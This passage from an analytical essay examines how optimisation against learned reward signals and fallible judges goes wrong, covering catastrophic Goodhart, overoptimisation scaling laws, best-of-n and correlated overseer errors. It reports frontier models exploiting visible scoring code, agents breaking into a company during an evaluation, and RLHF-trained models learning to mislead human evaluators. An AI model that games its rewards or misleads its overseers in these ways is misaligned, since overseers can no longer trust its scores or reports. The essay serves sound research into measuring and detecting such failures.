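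This protection depends on scores having a cap, and a learned reward model may not have one. Suppose the reward model gives those one-in-a-million outputs a score of 239 when they are worth 0, and scores everything else correctly between 0 and 100. More than half of the new policy's outputs will then be harmful, although the reward model's average error on the reference policy's outputs is only 0.00024 points.

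### Coverage and pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, researchers train a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot collect new data. They avoid the impossibility results by assuming that the log covers the relevant behaviour. A strong version of this assumption requires data on everything that any policy might do. A weaker version requires data only on what one good policy would do, and this is enough if the optimiser is pessimistic.

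Suppose developers know, for every output x, a margin b(x) such that R̂(x) is within b(x) of R*(x). The margin is small where they have plenty of data. A pessimistic optimiser picks the output with the highest R̂ − b. For any comparison output x*,

R*(x) ≥ R̂(x) − b(x) ≥ R̂(x*) − b(x*) ≥ R*(x*) − 2b(x*).

The loss depends only on the margin at x*. The signal can be very wrong about outputs the data don't cover, as long as their margins are correspondingly wide.

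For example, suppose people rate software patches with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. Patch A has 300 ratings with an average of 90, and patch B has a single rating of 95. Two standard errors are about 2.3 points for A and 40 for B. An ordinary optimiser picks B, while a pessimistic one subtracts these margins, compares 87.7 with 55, and picks A. If the margins are right, A is at most 4.6 points worse than any patch with equally good data. But the pessimistic optimiser picks A even if B is much better.

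Pessimism can't help the team with the ten folders. The best choice is the whole good folder, but no past run came close to it, so its margin is enormous. Pessimism also requires margins that cover the actual error. Three hundred ratings reduce random error, but if every rater makes the same mistake, the average is wrong by more than the calculated margin.

Coverage can be easier to achieve when outputs share features. Liu and colleagues describe a common type of reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of features taken from the language model, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. Fitting it to human comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If R* has this form, developers need comparisons that vary in all the important directions in this feature space, not examples of every possible response. But the comparisons only determine weights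 for features that differ within pairs. If neither patch in any pair changes the test script, the data provide no information about the weight on tampering, however many pairs people compare.

### Assumptions that make past data sufficient

The folder example depends on files that become worthless in combination. Researchers measure this loss by a function's curvature, c, the largest share of its stand-alone value that an item can lose when other items are already present. In a bad folder, the second file adds nothing, so c = 1. If items never overlap, c = 0.

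For each item, Balkanski and colleagues subtract the average value of the samples without it from the average value of the samples with it, then choose the k items with the largest differences. When the samples include each item independently with a moderate probability, this method guarantees about (1 − c)² of the optimum. They report that later work raised the guarantee to (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) and showed that no method can do better. The improved guarantee is 69% of the optimum for c = 0.2 and 40% for c = 0.5.

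Low curvature also limits the harm from errors in the signal. For curvature c and worst-case relative errors of ε, Horel and Singer give an algorithm with an approximation ratio of (1 − c) × ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))², however many items there are. With c = 0.2 and errors of 10%, it guarantees 54% of the optimal value.

Another remedy is to record more than a total. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, assume that each sample reveals which elements a set covers, not just how many. In the folder example, the records would name the features tested. Two runs that used different files from the same bad folder would then list the same feature, which would reveal the overlap.

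The algorithm estimates what an item covers by taking the elements common to all samples that contain the item. It then runs an ordinary coverage algorithm on these estimates and flips a coin to return either the result or the first sample. The estimates can only err by being too large, since an element that appears in every sample containing an item may be covered by something else in those samples. But with high probability, a random sample covers every element wrongly credited to an item. Together, the two candidate answers therefore cover at least as much as the estimates predicted, so picking one at random gets at least half of that on average. With greedy selection, this guarantees about 32% of the optimum.

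The theorem of Chen and colleagues requires three conditions: samples must stay within the budget of k items, every item must appear reasonably often, and the presence of one item must not make others more likely. They prove that a constant ratio is impossible if any one of these conditions is dropped. Qian and colleagues object that the method has limited use because most datasets record only values. Human raters can give more than a score by saying what they liked about an answer, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of feedback.

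Balkanski and colleagues also show that accuracy alone is enough if a learner can get within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the true value on every set. Greedy selection on the learned function then keeps nearly all of its 1 − 1/e guarantee. This condition is very strict, but they show that it isn't always necessary. When a set is worth only as much as its best item, samples are enough to find the optimum even though they don't determine the values of all the other sets.

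Learning can also preserve a guarantee when the true objective is computable. *Learning structured approximations of combinatorial optimization problems* (Parmentier, 2023) trains a model to translate a hard problem into an easier one that fast algorithms can solve. One application is designing a network in two stages, where some connections must be chosen before later prices are known. If some setting of the model reproduces an algorithm with a proven approximation ratio, the trained model keeps that ratio. Training relies on calculating the true objective value of each solution the model produces, which developers can't do with R*.

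### Accuracy along the optimiser's path

An optimiser does not evaluate most of the possible outputs. When greedy selection picks 10 of 1,000 items, it evaluates 9,955 sets, while there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. In September 2026, Qian and colleagues proposed that the learned signal needs to be accurate only on the solutions that the optimiser evaluates while running on that signal, a condition they call algorithm-dependent learnability.

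The usual proof for greedy selection uses the function's value only at sets the algorithm evaluates, so it still works with a small allowance for error at each step. The table gives the resulting guarantees for a function with diminishing returns.

| Largest relative error on the path | Choosing 10 items | Choosing 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

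Errors accumulate over the steps, so a longer path needs a more accurate signal.

Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent on convex functions, which moves repeatedly in the direction of steepest descent. This method uses slopes rather than values, so only the slopes need to be accurate. If the learned slope is wrong by at most ζ at each point visited, the true slope is at most G, and no two points are further apart than D, the loss after T steps is at most

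(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

With G and D equal to 1, an error of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the loss is at most about 0.02.

These theorems don't contradict the impossibility results, because they don't show that a learner can meet the condition. For coverage functions in general, it can't. In the folder example, greedy selection on the learned predictor takes one file from each folder and then considers a second file from the good one. The predictor assigns this file no value, although it would test a new feature, so the signal is wrong on the path that greedy selection takes.

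The path also depends on the signal, so correcting the signal where the last run went wrong may send the next run somewhere else. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the path is unavailable in practice. Their method builds artificial paths by linking nearby designs of increasing value in stored data, guided by the slopes of several learned models. It then trains a generative model to continue such paths. The method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five tasks from a design benchmark. They describe the theory as motivation for the method, not proof that it works, and a good rank doesn't limit how badly the method could do on a new task.

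### Whether a language model's path is predictable

Best-of-n evaluates only n draws from the reference policy, so developers know in advance which distribution the evaluated outputs will come from, and data from that policy are the right data. Qian and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Rosenfeld and colleagues for a related problem, in which the optimiser only has to compete with the best of a sampled set of solutions. This is possible for a class of functions exactly when the class is PMAC learnable. Accuracy on past data can therefore survive selection among a moderate number of ordinary outputs, but not among so many that rare errors turn up.

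Ordinary training is harder to predict because the policy that generates the outputs keeps changing, though usually gradually. Liu and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training method that limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one. The next outputs should therefore resemble the current ones. Developers could track the changes rather than predict them, by having people rate a sample of current outputs before each update and refitting the signal to those ratings.

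The theorems for greedy selection and gradient descent require accuracy at every point the optimiser visits, but checking a sample of outputs only establishes average accuracy. If people check 1,000 outputs and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A training run that scores a million outputs could include up to 3,000 serious errors, and training would reinforce those outputs that the signal overrates.

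An experiment could show how predictable the path is, using tasks on which R* is computable, such as writing small programs that a computer can check on every permitted input. Researchers would first train a reward model on the reference policy's outputs, then train a policy against it and save every output that policy produced during training. They would fit a second reward model to the true values of the saved outputs, and a third to the true values of an equal number of new outputs from the reference policy. Finally, they would train a fresh copy of the reference policy against each of the second and third models and measure the signal's errors and the regret at every stage.

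If the path is predictable, the model fitted to the saved outputs should be nearly as accurate on the new run as on the old one, and it should lead to less regret than the third model. If correcting the signal leads the policy to different errors, the model's accuracy on the saved outputs will not carry over to the new run. Repeating the procedure for several rounds would show whether the errors shrink or keep changing. If they keep changing, developers would have to keep measuring R* throughout training, and no dataset collected beforehand would be enough.

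## How large are a signal's errors among the outputs it scores highest?

Optimisation favours the outputs that the signal scores highest, so whether limiting optimisation helps depends on the signal's errors on those outputs rather than on its average error.

For best-of-n, everything depends on one curve. Rank the reference policy's outputs by score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard formula for the average true value of best-of-n:

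∫ Q(u) × n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weights n·u^(n−1) concentrate near u = 1. With 64 draws, the chosen output has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that the true value of best-of-n changes direction no more often than Q does. For the coding agent, Q climbs from 20 to 100 and then drops to 0 in the top 1%, so the true value of best-of-n rises to a single peak and then falls as n grows. If Q never falls, extra draws never lower the true value, however large the errors are.

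### Normal errors

Suppose that an output's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an output scores 4, its quality and error are each 2 on average, because they have the same distribution. On average, half of any increase in the score is therefore an increase in quality, no matter how high the score goes.

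*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The real share of a gain in score is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, a tenth of the gain is real.

When quality and error have equal variances, the highest score among 1,000 draws averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is quality. Selecting from the same draws with a perfect signal would give an average quality of 3.24. As the number of draws increases, the gap between score and quality grows without limit, but average quality also rises, so further optimisation never lowers it.

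### Heavy-tailed errors

Now suppose that quality is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. An output could score 10 because its quality and error are both 5, or because its quality is 0 and its error is 10. The second case is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. With normal errors, the first would be about 70 billion times as likely as the second.

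The highest scores therefore provide very little information about quality. Outputs that score 4 have an average quality of about 1.4. The average falls to 0.4 at a score of 10 and to 0.04 at a score of 100, which is hardly better than a random draw.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy and have a finite average, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If true quality has a light tail, its average under such a policy approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence approaches zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

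One can build such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of errors above t to 10/t. In this example, the average error then rises by about 15, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those errors have become. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

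| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error, before | Chance of a larger error, after | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

Quality doesn't change, because it is independent of the error. A KL penalty is very small for both policies, but the χ² penalty described earlier would rule them out.

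The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, and perhaps quality too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed level. A policy can then raise its score without increasing the divergence by making a rare exploit more extreme, and quality probably ends up near where it started.

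A cap on the score would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. If developers cap its reward in both directions, the agent has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high quality if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. Gui and colleagues study the case where quality has an upper limit, and find three outcomes when error is independent of quality and another when it depends on quality.

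| Error | Average true value at the very highest scores | Best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The maximum | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor per point | Between the average and the maximum | Levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | The reference policy's average | Falls back to that average |
| Normal, but more spread out for some outputs than others | The value of the outputs with the widest spread | Can end below a random draw |

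With normal errors, each further point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score must partly reflect quality. With Laplace errors, the factor is constant. If half of all outputs are correct, correct outputs score 1 point higher on average, and the Laplace scale is 1, then 73% of the highest-scoring outputs are correct, and that share does not rise at even higher scores.

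The case in the last row can arise even when scores are normally distributed. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If both kinds are equally common, an answer that scores 2 is twice as likely to be right as wrong, but one that scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be wrong as right. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n failed in this way even though the signal ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

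An unbiased signal can also have large errors among the outputs it scores highest. Kwa and colleagues describe a signal whose errors average zero at every level of quality. It is noisy for ordinary outputs and exact for very good and very bad ones, so the highest scores go to ordinary outputs with large errors.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked normal, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random text was ambiguous.

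Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the chat model, would have a KL divergence of 13.4 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. A heavy tail would have allowed a far larger gain with far less divergence.

These measurements are of the signal, but the theorems about independent errors depend on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed score is unlikely to hide a heavy-tailed error. However, they point out that earlier experiments found that true quality fell under strong optimisation, which independent light-tailed errors cannot cause. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality depend on each other, in which case light tails do not rule out such a fall.

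### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran those earlier experiments, using the GPT-3 models of the time. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the language model's outputs with the gold model.

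With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the rise in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope of the first formula to zero gives the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 draws, and fall to zero at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

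Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit data up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

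If the errors had been independent and normal, β would have been zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the linear part of the loss to such noise, and β mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If they are right, β measures how errors worsen as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. When they added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on the divergence reached, so the penalty did no more than early stopping would have. They warned that the penalty result might depend on their training settings.

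The paper also estimates, from its formula rather than from measurements, how much refitting the reward model during training would help. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers an equal share of the total distance d in each of k rounds, the final gold score would be β·d·log k higher than without refitting.

The gold model produced all the labels, so it is an exact R* for these experiments, though not for people. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

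### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends scaling laws to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data are not enough to choose between them.

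Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a share p of all responses suit any given prompt, and developers have M comparisons. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most K from a reference policy that knows nothing about quality,

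gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the thin-tail bound described earlier, applied to quality instead of error. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of 2pM normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and 3 million allow at most 4.2σ. Divergence much beyond log(2pM) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

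Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold score rose in line with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of the variation when labels were exact and 95–96% when noise flipped about a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest reward model with noisy labels.

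Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold score. The rule therefore predicts how much a well-chosen n can achieve, but developers without a gold model would still have to find that n.

The true value does not always peak and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which it rises steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then recovers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is as good as any method at producing outputs that win comparisons, but that it can get worse if n is too large.

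Gui and colleagues used public data to test whether the responses that reward models score highest are less correct than average. They covered 13 reward models and five tasks whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were on average at least as correct as the full set of 32. The six exceptions were all in programming.

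Only one of the six reward models, Eurus, showed a clear rise and fall. Its correctness peaked at two draws and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered correctness from the second draw onwards, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Starling family, whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normal. In a separate test, the spread of a reward model's highest scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help.

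Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases would fail almost as well as the top-four measure did, with an AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.98. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a failing case above a sound one. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who know only a signal's average accuracy, but the evidence is limited because only nine of the 130 test cases were failures.

On mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues drew up to 256 answers and found no reliable decline for any of four reward models that saw both question and answer. Huang and colleagues, however, found that their weakest reward model lowered accuracy at 8,192 draws, and Jain and colleagues report that best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n in tests on mathematics and general knowledge. The results are compatible, because Gui and colleagues stopped at 256 answers and a decline could still appear by 8,192.

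Gui and colleagues show that if two signals differ only in how they score the top share δ of outputs, their best-of-n values differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of true values. A flaw in the top 0.01% changes the result by at most 0.3 points out of 100 when n is 32, but by up to 63 points when n is 10,000. The coding agent would pass their test because the top eighth of its outputs has an average true value of 92, compared with 73.8 overall, but its best-of-100 value is only 36.6.

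Reinforcement learning can go wrong much earlier. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned a higher proxy reward as it learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

The logged figure is probably not comparable with the divergences above, so that combination may not be the dramatic failure of KL limits it appears to be. By a standard inequality, if the divergence over whole answers were 0.007, the probability of any event could change by at most 6 percentage points. So either the log recorded an average per word or word fragment, or much of the measured drop was chance. The decline itself is not in doubt, because accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower after training than before.

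The score can also rise while quality stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated process that repeatedly revised a system's instructions. After one revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, the judge passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

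### Reward hacking in frontier systems

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, where it could see the full scoring code. It did so in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks, where it usually could not see the full code. An error rate measured on tasks that hide the scoring code can therefore greatly underestimate the rate on tasks that show it.

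Exploits can also dominate a measurement of ability. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. This range does not measure how often the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

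In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests with this flaw.

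The audit covered low-scoring outputs, where correct work appears to fail. It estimates how far the signal underrates a very good policy, which is one of the two errors that bound regret. To estimate the other, auditors would have to examine passing patches and count those a maintainer would reject.

### What a bound would need

Some of these observations estimate a quantity in a bound, often using a substitute for R*. Others show only that score and quality can diverge.

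| Observation | Quantity estimated | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, top four of 32 responses | Q near the top, for checkable tasks | Anything beyond 32 draws |
| Gao and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues | Gain in R* at each level of optimisation | Whether people resemble the gold model |
| Kwa and colleagues, tails of scores | Tail of the signal | Tail of the error, and its dependence on quality |
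| OpenAI's audit | How far tests underestimate correct work | How far they overestimate wrong work |
| METR (2025) | How often a trained model's score is an exploit | Exploits that METR missed, and how much each one costs |
| METR (June 2026); Wahi; *Better Call Reward* | None | Errors at a given rank or level of optimisation |

Data on deliberate exploits do not fill these gaps. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a collection that includes 3,632 agent runs in which an exploit earned the reward. The collection's creators had prompted the agents to look for exploits, so the number cannot be used to estimate how often agents exploit rewards unprompted. The paper's detector caught 83% of the exploits in a test set and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught only 9% of the exploits when the agents' written reasoning was removed.

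No published study measures the true value of a frontier model's outputs at increasingly high ranks of its own training signal. Developers could feasibly do this for tasks that experts can check, because scoring outputs takes little compute. They could score 3 million outputs and have experts thoroughly examine the 300 that score highest. If the experts found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors in the top 0.01% would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

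They would need to repeat this at several stages of training and run similar checks on outputs with low scores, to find any good work among them. The experts would also have to be better judges than the people whose ratings trained the signal.

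## Are overseers' mistakes random or systematic?

Proofs about oversight usually assume the judge is either correct or wrong at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several people judge the same output. But if people share a mistake, adding more judges won't remove it, and optimisation can lead a system to produce the outputs they misjudge.

### Eleven judges

Suppose eleven judges each assess 70% of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong only when at least six judges err, so it is right 92% of the time. If all eleven misjudge the same 30% of outputs, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge. The table adds a case in between.

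| Judges' mistakes | One judge | Majority of eleven | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| One output in ten fools everyone, other mistakes independent | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| All on the same outputs | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Adding judges to a panel makes it more likely to judge an output correctly only if most people would judge that output correctly. If most people would get it wrong, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

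Optimisation makes shared mistakes worse. When mistakes are independent, every wrong answer has the same 8% chance of passing the panel of eleven, so a policy cannot learn which wrong answers are more likely to pass. In the middle row, where overseers share mistakes, a policy can learn which wrong answers fool the whole panel and get them approved every time.

High agreement between judges does not by itself show that they are accurate. Two judges who are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions agree on 58% of them if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if they make the same mistakes.

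AISI describes human judges' biases as highly correlated over time and across judges. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that shared weights, data and training methods may make AI outputs more correlated than people's work. They also expect optimisation to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier studies that found AI judges from different model families biased in the same directions, although its own experiments used only one family.

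### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A system can sometimes learn from flawed labels without copying their flaws. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels written by GPT-2, a much weaker model. GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2, though less accurate than when it trained on correct labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound on the error of a strong student trained on a weak supervisor's labels:

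student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

Errors here are average squared differences from the true values, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The theorem has three conditions:

- The student learns the function in its class that best fits the supervisor's labels.
- The class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. This holds when developers retrain only the last linear layer of a network.
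- The class contains the true function.

The proof treats functions as points in space. The student is the point in its class nearest to the supervisor. Because the class is convex, the whole line from the student to the truth lies inside it. This line must make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the student to the supervisor, because otherwise a small step from the student towards the truth would reach a point in the class closer to the supervisor. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

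For example, suppose a supervisor scores equal numbers of complete repairs, worth 100 points, and partial repairs, worth 50. It overrates every partial repair by 10 points. It also adds or subtracts 10 points from every score depending on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the patch has an odd or even number of characters. The student can give each kind of repair its own score but can't use the irrelevant detail.

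| | Complete repairs | Partial repairs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Supervisor's labels | 90 or 110 | 50 or 70 | 150 |
| Student's predictions | 100 | 60 | 50 |

The misfit is 100, so the bound on the student's error is 150 − 100 = 50, which equals its actual error. The student removed the irregular errors and kept the consistent one.

All three conditions can hold even when supervisors share an error, but the further assumption that the student can't represent the supervisor's errors fails. If the only error were the extra 10 points for partial repairs, the student would reproduce the labels perfectly, the misfit would be zero, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. A capable language model can probably learn most biases that people share, because those biases follow regular patterns.

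Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any true values, so they can calculate the guaranteed improvement if they trust that the conditions hold. Charikar and colleagues add error terms for when the class contains only an approximation of the true function, or when the student sees a limited number of labels. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

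These terms matter in practice. In one experiment on predicting a molecular property, a strong model learned from eight weak supervisors in turn. Its error was always 3% to 19% higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This simple formula was still useful for choosing a supervisor, because the strong model performed best when it learned from the one with the lowest predicted error.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual one for training classifiers. For model classes that aren't convex, the student combines k strong models, and the bound has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. The improvement still depends on misfit, so these theorems give no more protection than the original result against errors that the student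 can copy.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Developers also use AI judges to estimate how often a new model is right. To correct for a judge's bias, they can have people check a sample of outputs, then subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its overall estimate.

Without this correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so model A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and model B on only 85, and the judge ranks the worse model first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on yes-or-no questions, the ranking is always reversed when every model is right wherever the judge is right.

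Under their main theorem, if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, the correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. This holds even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. The saving is limited for the following reasons:

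1. Guessing that every answer is right is wrong 10% of the time, while following the judge is wrong 15% of the time. The best guess is therefore "right" whatever the judge's verdict.
2. If r is the chance that an answer is right given the verdict, r is then always at least 1/2. The remaining variance, r(1 − r), is at least (1 − r)/2, which averages at least 0.05.
3. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so the judge saves at most 44% of them.

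The limit approaches one half as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot conversations, using models available in 2024. When judges gave plain verdicts, the possible saving exceeded half only when the best models judged a far weaker one. Judges that gave probabilities did somewhat better.

The number of labels can be reduced further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the theorem allows a tenfold reduction in labels. The same limits apply to poorly instructed human raters whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model.

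*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to describe a judge's errors in more detail than older methods do. It includes the judge's rates of correct and false approvals in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that some of a judge's error is random. For 43% of the response pairs compared, the judge's probability of preferring a given response was between 20% and 80%, so asking the judge again could change the verdict.

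### Training that made people worse judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether training a model to maximise a stand-in for human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to judgements on the same kind of task and one to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests.

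Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then evaluated outputs from before and after training, without being told which were which. Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and programmers had ten minutes per program. Correctness hardly improved, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they approved wrong outputs.

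| Training signal | Evaluation errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Several of these results point to shared mistakes. Most evaluators became less accurate, so the change can't be due to a few gullible people. The error rate of 58.5% is also worse than guessing between the two answers, which purely random mistakes would not cause.

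Different evaluators' ratings of the programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between evaluators would have been about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Their ratings correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. The evaluators were relying on the same kind of check, and the trained model produced wrong programs that passed it.

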